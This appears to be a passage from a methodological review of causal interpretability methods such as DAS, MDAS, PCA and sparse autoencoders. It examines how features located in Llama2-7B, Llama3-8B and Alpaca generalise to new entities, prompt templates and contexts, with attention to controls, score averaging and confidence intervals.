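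Huang and colleagues found that 512 or 2,048 dimensions worked best for most attributes with their DAS-based methods. A random control would be especially useful at those sizes, but they didn't run one. One random subspace might overlap by chance with directions the model uses, so it is better to draw several and report their range.

This control tests whether any subspace of the same size would work as well. Testing whether the search could have fitted meaningless labels equally well requires a separate control with arbitrary labels.

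### Why the average is not enough

Two MDAS results on new entities show what a Disentangle score can leave out. The PCA result in the last row comes from the same test of verbs.

| Attribute and method | Iso | Cause | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city's country, MDAS | 82.7 | 65.6 | 74.2 |
| A verb's past tense, MDAS | 88.4 | 1.2 | 44.8 |
| A verb's past tense, PCA | 4.6 | 95.3 | 50.0 |

For cities, MDAS transferred the source city's country about two times in three and usually left the other attributes alone. For verbs, it almost never transferred the past tense, but the averages alone make it look moderately successful. Its Iso score of 88.4 is lower than the score of about 95 that a feature that does nothing would get.

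PCA, by contrast, nearly always transferred the past tense, but it also changed almost everything else about the verb. Its average is five points higher than MDAS's, although neither method isolated the past tense.

*PLOT*, the 2026 paper on proposing sites for DAS, argues for separate test sets for this reason. Its sensitivity set contains pairs in which the source changes the value of the target variable, and its invariance set contains pairs in which that value stays the same. Earlier work mixed the two. If 90% of the pairs in a mixed set require no change, a method that changes nothing scores 90%. MIB's equal mix lowers this to 50% but still combines two kinds of failure in one number. Separate scores distinguish them, although *PLOT* averages the two scores in most of its main results.

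Both prompts in an invariance pair have the same value of the target variable, whereas RAVEL's Iso test uses prompts about a different attribute. For the country feature, an invariance pair could be Paris and Marseille. Both are in France, so swapping a true country feature between them should not change even the model's answer for the latitude of Paris. If the answer moves south, the feature contains more than the country. RAVEL's Iso pairs can include such cases, but scoring them separately would make this extra information easier to detect.

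If a single number is needed, the harmonic mean is better than the arithmetic mean because it is low whenever either score is low. It would be 73.2 for the country and 2.4 for the past tense with MDAS.

It also helps to sort the failed Cause tests by the answer the model gave. If the model still gives the base city's country, the feature had too little effect. If it gives a third country or no country, the swap disrupted the computation without transferring the right value. These two kinds of failure need different remedies, but both count as zero in the Cause score.

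### Measuring a generalisation gap

MDAS has an overall score of 60.1 on RAVEL's entity split and 65.6 on its template split. Both scores come from held-out data, so the 5.5-point difference between them is not a generalisation gap. If MDAS lost 20 points on new entities and 20 on new templates, the two scores could be identical. Measuring the gap requires a baseline score on familiar entities in familiar templates, which neither split provides.

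Without this baseline, even a clear failure is hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues write that MDAS features from early layers have low Cause scores because they fail to generalise to unseen entities. That may be right, but the scores would also be low if the features had never worked on the training entities. Likewise, the Cause score of 1.2 in the past-tense result shows that the feature doesn't work on new verbs, but not whether it ever worked on the training verbs.

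The joint division of cities and templates described earlier provides the missing baseline as one of its four cells. The base and source prompts of a pair should come from the same cell, since a pair with one familiar and one new city belongs to neither. Here is an example with invented Cause scores:

| | Familiar templates | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cities | 85 | 80 |
| New cities | 70 | 45 |

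The gap for new cities is 85 − 70 = 15 points, and the gap for new templates is 85 − 80 = 5. If the two effects added up, the feature would lose 20 points when both change and score 65. It scores 45, so half of the 40-point loss appears only when both change.

The cells should differ only in what is new. If the familiar cities are mostly large capitals and the new ones are small towns, part of the gap will come from how accurately the model answers questions about each group. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning cities to the familiar and new sets at random within each country and within bands of model accuracy. They should also work out the do-nothing level for each cell, because the model may answer new templates less accurately even without a swap.

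Cause and Iso need separate gaps because they can move in opposite directions. Suppose a feature scores 90 for Cause and 80 for Iso on familiar cities but has no effect on new ones. Cause falls to 0, while Iso rises to about 97. The Disentangle score drops from 85 to 48.5, a gap of only 36.5 points even though Cause fell by 90.

### Repeating the search

DAS starts from random directions and trains on the pairs in random order, so two runs can find different features. Researchers usually measure this variation by repeating the search with different random seeds. Huang and colleagues report a single run for each result. Muratore and Mathis also used one seed for their main comparison, which they say follows MIB's practice, but they repeated the search three times at one site. The scores there varied by about 0.9 points, roughly the effect of one test pair on the score.

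Other methods are much less stable. *PLOT* reports means and standard deviations over five seeds for MIB's multiple-choice task. For the position of the right option, full DAS averaged 92.2% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The simplest version of the paper's method, which chose among blocks of neurons in all layers at once, averaged 42.9% with a standard deviation of 33.8 points, so a single run could easily have scored 10% or 75%.

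Changing the seed while keeping the same training and test cities shows only how much the search varies. But a single random test set of 200 cities may be unusually easy. Researchers can redraw the split and refit the feature for each run to see how much the score depends on the split. They should report the range of scores across runs, not just the best one.

### Confidence intervals

RAVEL's entity split has 15,000 test pairs for cities, but they involve only about 200 cities. If the feature has a poor value for Tokyo, most pairs with Tokyo as the source will fail. A confidence interval that treats the pairs as independent will therefore be too narrow.

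If the Cause score of 65.6 for the country came from 2,500 of these pairs and the pairs were independent, the standard error would be about 0.95 points and the 95% interval would extend 1.9 points either way. But with 200 source cities, each city appears in an average of 12.5 pairs. If results for the same source city have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (12.5 − 1) × 0.5 = 6.75. The interval then extends 4.8 points either way, even before accounting for shared base cities and templates.

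A bootstrap can account for all of these if it resamples whole cities and whole templates instead of pairs. The feature stays fixed throughout:

1. Draw 200 cities at random from the 200 test cities, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw the same number of templates as in the test set, also with replacement.
3. Give each pair a weight by multiplying the number of times its base city, source city and each of its templates appeared in the draws.
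4. Calculate the weighted Cause and Iso scores.
5. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Leaving out a city in step 1 also removes every pair in which it is the base or the source. For Wikipedia sources, researchers can resample the sentences instead of source templates. If they held out whole countries, they should resample countries.

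To compare two methods, researchers can use the same draws for both and calculate the difference each time. The effect of cities that are hard for both methods then largely cancels out. To calculate an interval for the gap between familiar and new cities, they can draw the two sets of cities separately but use the same draw of templates for both, since both sets are tested with the same templates.

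The bootstrap works poorly with very few templates. With four test templates, about the number RAVEL has for each city attribute, drawing four with replacement gives only 35 combinations. If the scores on the four templates were 90, 85, 80 and 25, the average of 70 would describe none of them, and no interval could show how often a new template would score around 25. Researchers should report the score for each template separately when there are so few.

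## Results on entities the method has not seen

Some located features work about as well on new entities as on familiar ones, while others almost never work. The RAVEL experiments on Llama2-7B give the most detailed results, with separate scores for 23 attributes on new entities and on new templates.

### What probes could read from new entities

Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe for each attribute on activations from layer 7, at the last token of the entity's name. The table gives the accuracy for nine attributes on the development sets of the two splits.

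| Attribute | Distinct values | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| City's country | 158 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| City's language | 159 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| City's latitude | 122 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Laureate's prize field | 7 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Laureate's country of birth | 81 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Laureate's birth year | 145 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Object's colour | 12 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
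| Verb's past tense | 986 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

On new templates, the probes scored 1.00 for 22 of the 23 attributes and 0.99 for the other. The training data contained every entity in that test with its correct answer, so a probe could get a birth year right just by recognising the laureate. It can't do that with new entities, and accuracy on those ranges from 0.96 down to zero.

The zero for the past tense was almost inevitable, because a classifier can only choose among answers from its training data and every verb has its own past tense. Swaps don't have this limit, because the language model itself produces the answer. Birth years are a fairer test, since many laureates share one, but the probe's 0.01 is about what random guessing among 145 years would give. The 0.18 for latitude is far better than guessing, but it doesn't show how far off the wrong answers were, because the probes treat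 numbers as unrelated labels.

Some high scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. The probe for a laureate's gender scored 0.93 on new laureates, but fewer than one laureate in ten is a woman, so labeling every laureate a man would score about as well. No continent accounts for such a large share of the cities, so the 0.96 for continent does show that the probe learned something that applies to new cities.

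### Swapping features between new entities

For the interventions, Huang and colleagues used layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other types, and ran each search once. These are the results for a city's country, a laureate's country of birth and an object's colour:

| Attribute and method | Iso, new entities | Cause, new entities | Iso, new templates | Cause, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
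| City's country, MDAS | 82.7 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| City's country, DAS | 30.1 | 83.8 | 17.7 | 89.3 |
| Laureate's country of birth, MDAS | 88.8 | 28.0 | 86.6 | 72.8 |
| Laureate's country of birth, DAS | 80.9 | 25.3 | 37.1 | 72.8 |
| Object's colour, MDAS | 87.0 | 19.8 | 83.1 | 61.5 |
| Object's colour, DAS | 79.7 | 28.7 | 72.2 | 67.8 |

With MDAS, the Cause score for a city's country is only five points lower on new cities than on new templates. That difference could be chance, since the standard error on the 200 new cities alone is about 3.4 points. The difference is 45 points for a laureate's country of birth and 42 points for an object's colour. Chance in the choice of entities does not plausibly explain these larger differences, because the test sets of about 150 laureates and 100 objects give standard errors of about four points.

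DAS has the same pattern, but its result for the country of birth is harder to interpret. Its Cause score is 47 points lower on new laureates, while its Iso score is 44 points higher. Huang and colleagues chose the size of each feature by its Disentangle score on the development set, so they may have used a larger feature for new templates than for new laureates. A larger feature usually transfers the target attribute more often and changes more of the other attributes. The MDAS comparison is easier to interpret because its Iso scores differ by only two points.

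The adversarial probe also does much worse on new laureates. Its feature for the country of birth has a Cause score of 67.3 on new templates and 8.7 on new laureates.

RAVEL's overall scores obscure most of this because they combine Cause and Iso scores, which differ in opposite directions. Averaging the published DAS scores over the five entity types gives a Cause score of 47.7 on new entities and 63.5 on new templates, and an Iso score of 65.2 on new entities and 51.1 on new templates. These differences nearly cancel, so the overall DAS scores are close, at 56.5 on new entities and 57.3 on new templates. For MDAS, the Cause score is 15.7 points lower on new entities and the Iso score is 4.8 points higher, so the overall score is 5.5 points lower.

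### Is the feature failing, or is the test harder?

A low Cause score on new laureates could mean that the feature fails to generalise, or that no swap at that layer and token would change the answer for these people. PCA offers a rough check on the second explanation. Its best results usually came from its largest features, so a PCA swap replaces much of the activation, and PCA's directions don't depend on the attribute labels.

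For the country of birth, PCA has a Cause score of 70.0 on new laureates and 73.2 on new templates. So the activation for a new laureate contains the country of birth at layer 7, in a form that later layers use, and the MDAS feature fitted to other laureates misses most of it. The same goes for colour, where PCA scores 63.7 on new objects and 63.3 on new templates. PCA is still not a good way to locate either attribute, because it changes most of the other attributes too. Its Iso scores on new entities are 22.4 for country of birth and 35.1 for colour.

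For an object's biological category, MDAS scores 49.8 on new objects and 73.0 on new templates, and PCA scores 49.8 and 66.8. For texture, MDAS scores 46.5 and 65.0, and PCA scores 47.5 and 68.0. Both methods score lower on new objects for both attributes, so most of the difference probably comes from the test pairs rather than from the features.

For birth years, none of the seven methods has a Cause score above 2.3 on new laureates, and the best score on new templates is 12.3, so there was little to generalise. The model may take the birth year from another token or layer.

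For the past tense too, new entities are only part of the problem. DAS transfers the tense to new verbs 92.0% of the time, but its Iso score is 11.9, so it changes nearly everything else about the verb too. MDAS almost never transfers the tense to new verbs, and its Cause score on familiar verbs in new templates is still only 17.3. Apparently MDAS could not find a separate past-tense feature that worked well even for the verbs it trained on.

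On new cities, PCA transfers the continent 45.2% of the time, less often than either DAS or MDAS, so it is a reference point rather than an upper limit. A high PCA score shows that the information is there, but the information may also be there when the score is low.

### Which attributes transfer

The next table lists the Cause scores for all 23 attributes.

| Attribute | MDAS, new entities | DAS, new entities | PCA, new entities | MDAS, new templates |
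|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cities (layer 16)** | | | | |
| Continent | 69.2 | 86.4 | 45.2 | 64.9 |
| Country | 65.6 | 83.8 | 58.6 | 70.7 |
| Time zone | 62.4 | 74.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| Language | 51.7 | 74.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| Latitude | 47.6 | 63.2 | 44.2 | 57.0 |
| Longitude | 46.0 | 56.6 | 35.4 | 62.0 |
| **Laureates (layer 7)** | | | | |
| Gender | 78.0 | 77.7 | 81.0 | 73.0 |
| Prize field | 58.0 | 72.7 | 78.3 | 72.0 |
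| Country of birth | 28.0 | 25.3 | 70.0 | 72.8 |
| Award year | 4.0 | 5.0 | 22.7 | 27.4 |
| Birth year | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| **Physical objects (layer 7)** | | | | |
| Category | 49.8 | 52.0 | 49.8 | 73.0 |
| Texture | 46.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 65.0 |
| Colour | 19.8 | 28.7 | 63.7 | 61.5 |
| Size | 19.5 | 24.0 | 50.5 | 46.0 |
| **Occupations (layer 7)** | | | | |
| Gender bias | 70.0 | 75.7 | 61.7 | 85.5 |
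| Industry | 17.5 | 29.3 | 38.0 | 38.7 |
| Work location | 14.5 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 27.0 |
| Duty | 12.0 | 23.0 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| **Verbs (layer 7)** | | | | |
| Pronunciation | 25.0 | 19.5 | 66.5 | 44.0 |
| Definition | 6.5 | 12.0 | 59.5 | 21.5 |
| Third-person singular | 2.5 | 85.8 | 93.3 | 24.3 |
| Past tense | 1.2 | 92.0 | 95.3 | 17.3 |

MDAS scores lower on new entities than on new templates for 19 of the 23 attributes. The exceptions are a city's continent, time zone and language, and a laureate's gender. The language score is unusually low on new templates. A city's country, continent and time zone transfer well to new cities, and a laureate's prize field transfers fairly well. The clearest failures to transfer are country of birth, colour and size, since swaps using PCA at the same site can work on new entities for these attributes.

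The score for a laureate's gender depends on very few people. A pair is informative only if it contains a man and a woman, and a test set of 150 laureates probably includes only about ten women. If a few of them had unusual activations, the score could change a lot.

The number of possible answers doesn't explain which attributes transfer. Country and time zone have more than 150 values each and transfer well, while size has four and transfers badly. Probe accuracy doesn't predict transfer either, even at the same layer. The probe for an object's size was 86% accurate on new objects, but swapping the MDAS feature changed the size correctly only 19.5% of the time. For the gender bias of an occupation (whether the model refers to someone in it as "he" or "she"), the probe scored only 0.17 on new occupations, yet the swap worked 70.0% of the time.

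The cities were tested nine layers deeper than everything else, and depth strongly affects results on new entities, so the comparison doesn't show that Llama2-7B represents cities more generally than people or objects.

### Layer by layer

Huang and colleagues repeated the MDAS search for a city's country at different layers and scored each feature on new cities. Features from the early layers rarely changed the country. The researchers attribute this to a failure to generalise to unseen entities, but without a baseline on familiar cities, this explanation is uncertain. The Cause score became relatively high at about layer 8, but the Iso score there was roughly 50, meaning that the feature still changed the other attributes about half the time. By layer 16, the Iso score had risen to about 80 and the Disentangle score was at its highest.

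At layer 7, just before MDAS starts to work, the linear probe could already read the country of 78% of new cities, so the activations contained some information about a new city's country despite the early failures. The published results don't show whether later layers could use the information in that form.

Laureates, objects, occupations and verbs were all tested at layer 7. If their attributes separate at the same depth as a city's country, layer 7 was slightly too early for a feature to transfer to new entities and much too early for it to transfer cleanly. At layer 16, a laureate's country of birth might then score far higher than 28.0. But MDAS isolated this attribute at layer 7 for familiar laureates, with Cause and Iso scores of 72.8 and 86.6. The layer-by-layer scores cover only a city's country. Running the same search for country of birth at layers 7 to 16, with the same held-out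 laureates, would show whether the choice of layer explains the low score.

*HyperDAS* found a similar peak in Llama3-8B, which also has 32 layers. Both MDAS and the paper's own method separated city attributes best at around layer 15. This supports the result about depth in a second model, but the experiment did not test new cities.

### Newer models

*HyperDAS* reports much higher scores than RAVEL on several entity types, which a reader could mistake for progress on new entities. The table compares the Cause scores. Its Llama2-7B figures are averages over the attributes that both papers tested, so they leave out two of the four verb attributes and the gender bias of occupations.

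| Entity type | MDAS on Llama2-7B, new entities | MDAS on Llama2-7B, new templates | MDAS on Llama3-8B | HyperDAS method on Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 57.1 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 70.8 |
| Laureates | 34.0 | 51.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Objects | 33.9 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 92.7 |
| Occupations | 14.7 | 32.6 | 50.7 | 50.4 |
| Verbs | 1.9 | 20.8 | 74.3 | 93.0 |

The Llama3-8B columns report results on entities that were also in the training data. An appendix to the paper counts 928 laureates in the training data and 928 in the test data. RAVEL has only 928 laureates, so all the test laureates must also have been in training. The training data also includes all 3,552 cities, 986 verbs, 799 occupations and 563 objects. The paper describes its training and test prompts as completely disjoint, which would make this a test of new prompts about familiar entities, not of new entities. The paper uses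 "entity split" to mean the division into cities, laureates and so on, which is misleading for readers who know RAVEL.

MDAS scores on Llama3-8B are closer to RAVEL's results on new templates than to its results on new entities, except for cities, where all the MDAS scores are about the same. This would be expected if the entities are familiar, although the model, the layer and the amount of training data also differ. A test on new entities is most needed for the verb result, a Cause score of 93.0 with an Iso score of 98.9. Those scores would be remarkable on new verbs, given how badly MDAS did on them in Llama2-7B.

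There is a further reason to run this test. DAS learns one subspace for an attribute and uses it for every pair. The second network in *HyperDAS* reads the activations of both prompts, computes a vector v from them and from a description of the attribute, and uses v to reflect a learned subspace R′ into a new one:

R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ / vᵀv)

Since v depends on the prompts, the subspace can change from one pair of cities to the next. The network could therefore learn a slightly different subspace for each training city, and it might not produce a good one for a city it had never processed.

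Two results in the paper suggest that this freedom matters less than it might. The vectors for the same attribute form a tight cluster, so the subspaces for different pairs are probably similar. An ablation on cities also removed the attention modules through which the second network reads the two prompts, so that v could depend only on the description. The Cause score fell only from 70.8 to 68.2, and the Iso score fell from 93.9 to 83.9. So most of the success in changing the target attribute doesn't require a subspace tailored to the pair. A single subspace can still overfit to the training cities, as the MDAS results on laureates suggest.

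Mueller and colleagues report no separate score for new cities in their main results for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 on MIB's city task. The split is undocumented, so even a high score on this task can't be counted as a result on new entities.

### Sparse autoencoders

RAVEL reports separate Cause scores for sparse autoencoders on Llama2-7B, averaging 29.2 on new entities and 32.0 on new templates across the five entity types. The difference is much smaller than for DAS or MDAS, but both scores are low and do not distinguish between two kinds of feature.

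Some features change the target attribute on new entities but also change most other attributes. The country feature has a Cause score of 70.0 and an Iso score of 40.4 on new cities, and the colour feature has scores of 63.2 and 34.2 on new objects. Others change almost nothing, including the target attribute. The language feature has an Iso score of 91.8 on new cities but changes the language only 5.0% of the time, and about as rarely (4.5%) on familiar cities in new templates.

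For an object's category, the Cause score falls from 70.0 on new templates to 7.9 on new objects, while the Iso score rises from 39.9 to 94.2. This pattern would appear if the search on the development set had picked many dictionary units in the template split and very few in the entity split, so the drop in Cause is probably not a real collapse. The two Disentangle scores are only four points apart, so a small change in either could have reversed the choice.

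Evaluations on newer models give less evidence about new entities. *HyperDAS* includes an autoencoder baseline for Llama3-8B, but trains and tests it on the same data, in which every test entity is familiar. Mueller and colleagues concluded that autoencoder units were no better than ordinary neurons, but they based this on all their tasks together. *From Directions to Regions* replaces the autoencoder with a model that divides the activations into regions, and fits it to 100 million activations from general text. This model beat a learned mask on five of eight localisation tasks, but that count doesn't separate new entities from familiar ones either.

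## Results on new prompt templates and contexts

Some tests on new templates are easier than they look, because two templates that differ only after the city's name produce the same activation at the name. If a probe that reads this activation classifies Paris correctly in "{E} is in the continent of", it must also do so in "{E} is a city in the continent of", because its input is the same.

Identical activations can explain only some of the near-perfect probe scores on RAVEL's new templates. Many templates have different text before the city's name, often because they start with a different solved example. Replacing Toronto with Tokyo in that example can change every activation that follows. The probes still scored 1.00 for almost every attribute, so the activation at a familiar city's name apparently stays recognisable when the earlier text changes.

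An interchange intervention is a real test of a new template even when the activations are identical, because a feature in the right place can still fail. Huang and colleagues swap part of the Paris activation at layer 16. The swap produces the same vector in both prompts, but different words follow it, and the model has to use the vector to output "Asia" after processing those words. The phrasing can also affect how much the later tokens have already taken from the original Paris activation. If they already carry "Europe" at layer 12, a swap at layer 16 comes too late.

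For cities, all seven methods had lower average Iso scores on new templates than on new cities. The difference ranged from 4 points for MDAS (89.8 to 85.9) to 11 for the sparse autoencoder (81.9 to 70.8). Some of the difference may come from feature size, which Huang and colleagues chose separately for each split. Cause scores rose for some attributes and fell for others.

### Why language does badly

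New phrasings reduce performance most when the attribute is a city's language. The table gives the Cause scores of all seven methods for language, latitude and longitude. MDBM is binary masking with the same additional training as MDAS.

| Method | Language, new cities | Language, new templates | Latitude, new cities | Latitude, new templates | Longitude, new cities | Longitude, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
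| PCA | 33.3 | 19.0 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 35.4 | 53.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 5.0 | 4.5 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 21.2 | 26.5 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.0 | 43.0 | 48.2 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 72.5 |
| DBM | 54.3 | 36.0 | 59.8 | 61.4 | 57.0 | 69.0 |
| MDBM | 52.3 | 32.0 | 55.2 | 58.2 | 54.4 | 66.5 |
| DAS | 74.0 | 54.0 | 63.2 | 77.6 | 56.6 | 72.5 |
| MDAS | 51.7 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 57.0 | 46.0 | 62.0 |

Every method scores lower for language on new templates than on new cities, but higher for longitude. Latitude scores are also higher for all methods except PCA. With MDAS, the language feature has a Disentangle score of about 55 on new templates. A feature that does nothing would score about 49, since the model answers 97.1% of the city prompts correctly.

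The simplest explanation is that the templates were divided unevenly by chance. The test on new cities uses all the templates for an attribute, while the test on new templates uses only about a quarter of them. If that quarter happened to contain the hardest language templates and the easiest longitude templates, all the methods' scores would change in the same direction on each attribute, as they mostly do. PCA's result supports this explanation, since it lost 14 points even though its directions don't depend on language labels.

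Luck in choosing the test pairs is a less likely explanation. All seven language scores on new templates are multiples of 0.5, which is what 200 test pairs would produce. If those pairs were independent, the standard error of a score of 20 would be about three points, far less than the 32 points MDAS lost. But the pairs probably share only a few templates, and Huang and colleagues don't report scores for individual templates, so a few hard templates could explain the low average.

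There may also have been too few language templates to learn from. Huang and colleagues don't say how many of their 90 city templates are about language, but *mib ravel* gives a rough idea of the mix. Its prompts include at least 17 templates for language, 19 for continent and 22 for country, so language isn't unusually short of templates there.

The language templates are more varied than the country templates, however. Of the 22 country templates, 20 follow one of two patterns and differ only in the solved example. Twelve of the 17 language templates follow one of two patterns, but the other five each have their own wording, such as "The official language of {E} is". A random split will therefore put more unfamiliar wording into the language test than into the country test. The four latitude and longitude templates that Huang and colleagues print are all JSON records, which may be why new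 templates for those attributes are easy.

One-of-a-kind templates can't easily explain the whole drop. If the MDAS feature failed completely on all of them and worked as usual on the rest, its score would fall from 51.7 to about 37, but it fell to 20. However, a test set of only three or four templates could contain a larger share of unusual ones, and the 90 templates used with Llama2-7B may be a different mix.

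Varying a prompt's wording can also change the question. In *mib ravel*, the language label for Thika, a town in Kenya, is "English". English is an official language of Kenya, but a prompt that starts "People in Thika speak" could just as well continue with "Swahili". Labels for country and longitude don't have this ambiguity. Huang and colleagues kept the templates that the model answers most accurately, which should have removed the worst cases.

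The extra drop for MDAS may have a different cause. Huang and colleagues found country and language hard to separate with all five of their supervised methods. DAS avoids the problem by changing both. MDAS is trained to change the language but not the country, and it may find directions that do this only in the training templates. If a new template leads the model to compute the language from the country, as "The official language of {E} is" might, the MDAS swap will fail because the country hasn't changed. MDBM is evidence against this explanation, since it has the same extra training and lost only about two points more than DBM.

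Researchers could separate these explanations by scoring each template individually and repeating the search with different training and test splits. If the same few templates work when they are in the training set but fail whenever they are in the test set, the feature depends on the wording. If they fail even in the training set, the swap itself doesn't work for those questions.

### Changing the context in Alpaca

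In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested larger changes of context a year before RAVEL. They studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model, on the task of saying "yes" if a price lay between two limits and "no" otherwise. The prompt gave the limits first, for example $1.30 and $8.55, and then the price.

Wu and colleagues tested the hypothesis that Alpaca computes two true-or-false values, one for whether the price is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit, and answers "yes" if both are true. To find these values, they introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of each subspace along with its directions. They searched seven layers and every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt.

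They then kept the learned features fixed and changed the prompt:

- They put one of 20 irrelevant sentences before the instruction, such as "Beans in my boots?" or "Kiwis fly in their dreams."
- They asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".
- In a separate search for the lower limit only, they trained on prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars and tested on prices between 2.51 and 5.51. (These are the limits in the instruction; the price itself could lie outside them.)

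All these changes come before the price, so they can alter the activations at the price tokens and at later tokens. This makes them a stricter test than a new template that starts with the same words. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which Alpaca gives the expected answer, and each accuracy in the table is the highest across all layers and tokens. The correlation measures whether the swaps work at the same layers and tokens as in the main experiment.

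| Test | Alpaca's accuracy without a swap | Highest interchange accuracy | Correlation with the main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits, original prompts | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Both limits, irrelevant sentence added | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Both limits, "True" and "False" | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Lower limit, training range | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Lower limit, new range | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

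With irrelevant sentences in the prompt, the score fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. Wu and colleagues put the loss at 2%, although the rounded scores are three points apart. The small drop is good evidence that the features don't depend on the exact prompt. But a score of 0.83 is less impressive than it looks, because a random rotation scored 0.53 at a layer and token where the learned one scored 0.83. About half of the expected answers therefore don't require a learned rotation.

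The changes were also mild in that the added sentences were short and had nothing to do with money. A sentence such as "The last one cost 4.20 dollars" would have been a harder test, since the model would have to distinguish two prices. The best layer and token could also differ between tests, so the highest scores alone don't prove that a single location worked in all of them. The high correlations make this less of a concern.

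Wu and colleagues also ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a model with the same architecture but random weights. The features it found scored up to 69% on the original task, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. Their accuracy dropped to zero on all the changed prompts. Changing the prompts therefore exposed features that the search had produced by chance. A feature in a trained model that works only with the training phrasing would be a harder case, because it could score far above 69% before the change.

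### Why the token position matters

The "True" and "False" test also shows that a feature is most likely to depend on the wording near the model's output. In Alpaca, the results of the two comparisons seem to be complete around layer 10, at a token shortly after the price, and the model later copies them to the last token of the prompt. When the answer words changed, most of the loss was at that last token, in the top layers. Leaving out those layers at that token raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.92. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model combines the result with the answer words only near the output.

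A swap in the top layers can therefore transfer the word "yes" instead of the fact that the price is within the limits. The two kinds of transfer get the same score when every prompt asks for "yes" or "no", but different scores when a prompt asks for "True", because "yes" is then the wrong answer.

The same applies to cities. At the last token of "Paris is in the continent of", the activation can depend on every word of the prompt, and the model may already have computed the answer, "Europe". The table compares this position with the last token of the city's name.

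| Change to the template | Feature at the city's last token | Feature at the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| New words after the city | Same activation, but later tokens may use it differently | New activation |
| New words before the city | New activation | New activation |
| New format for the answer, requested after the city | Same activation, but the output must change | New activation, which may already contain the answer in the new format |

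A feature at the city token has an advantage in template splits because some new templates change only the text after the city, which leaves the feature's input unchanged. Researchers who compare the two positions should use templates that change the text before the city. Otherwise the city feature may generalise better only because its input changed less.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses DAS at the last token, the natural place to study how a model chooses between answers. It learns two kinds of subspace, one for the category of the answer and one for the preferred answer within a category. It compares them with five random subspaces of the same size on held-out pairs of prompts. It then keeps the learned subspaces fixed and compares where matching prompts with and without a negation fall within them.

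Adding "not" to a prompt may change both the values in a subspace and how the model uses them. Comparing the values can't separate these effects. To check that the subspace has the same role in prompts with and without "not", researchers would also have to swap its values between negated prompts and score the answers.

### Paraphrases and other formats

Testing whether a concept has the same location in a new prompt template requires keeping the subspace fixed, without searching for it again. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports DAS results across several models, units, prompt templates and subspace sizes. A new model or subspace size requires a new search. If researchers also repeat the search for each template, success shows that every template has some subspace that works, but these could all be different subspaces.

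*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) fits transformations that predict how Llama3-8B-Instruct's activations for a story change when the prompt asks about the story's emotion instead of its topic. These transformations aren't features for a single attribute, but the paper tests them, without refitting, on three paraphrases of the emotion question and on stories left out of the fitting. The predictions were nearly as accurate as with the original wording, except in the earliest layers.

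That exception makes sense if early layers mostly represent the particular words and later layers represent what the question means. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the activations that the transformation predicts. A transformation could predict most of that variation and still miss the small part that determines the answer, so a high R² doesn't guarantee that a swap would work.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses interventions to test whether a subspace learned by DAS in one type of discourse context also works in another. In linguistics, a mental space is a situation that a text sets up, such as what somebody believes. The paper measures how often a swap succeeds without the learned subspace, and counts only the margin above that level. This is a useful precaution for any change of context, because the new prompts may be easier to disrupt, which would raise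 the raw score for reasons unrelated to the feature.

The paper also treats transfer between contexts as evidence that DAS found something the model uses, since a subspace that merely fitted its training data should not transfer. This argument is weaker when the contexts are similar, because an accidental fit could also transfer between contexts that share most of their wording.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) puts 3,125 cities from RAVEL in much stranger prompts. Some prompts give two solved examples, both about cities in Suriname, before asking about a city in another country. A model that copies from the examples would answer "Suriname". For multiple-choice exam questions, the paper replaces the option labels A, B, C and D with "Alfa", "Bravo", "Charlie" and "Delta".

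Both changes would test a located feature well. The Suriname examples come before the city, so they change the city's activation, and they also make a wrong answer more likely. If swapping in Tokyo's value of a country feature found on ordinary prompts still changed the answer to "Japan", the feature would work despite both effects. The new option labels would show whether a feature at the last token stores the position of the chosen option or only the letter the model is about to write.

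Some features fail on held-out examples even when the phrasing stays the same. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic, in two versions of a model with different amounts of post-training. The search used 1,024 training pairs and covered four layers and two token positions. On 64 held-out pairs, swaps gave the expected answer for one pair (1.6%) in one version and eight pairs (12.5%) in the other. The subspaces took up about half of the activation, so they were large enough to have an effect.

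These pairs contained new problems in the same controlled format. A further test with reworded problems would add little, since a low score could not be attributed to the wording.

### Ordinary text

Ordinary sentences differ most from the templates, but we can learn little about them from published scores. Huang and colleagues report combined scores for Wikipedia sources and queries. Mueller and colleagues score the two separately, but their base prompts are still templates. Neither result shows whether a feature can change what the model writes in the middle of an ordinary sentence.

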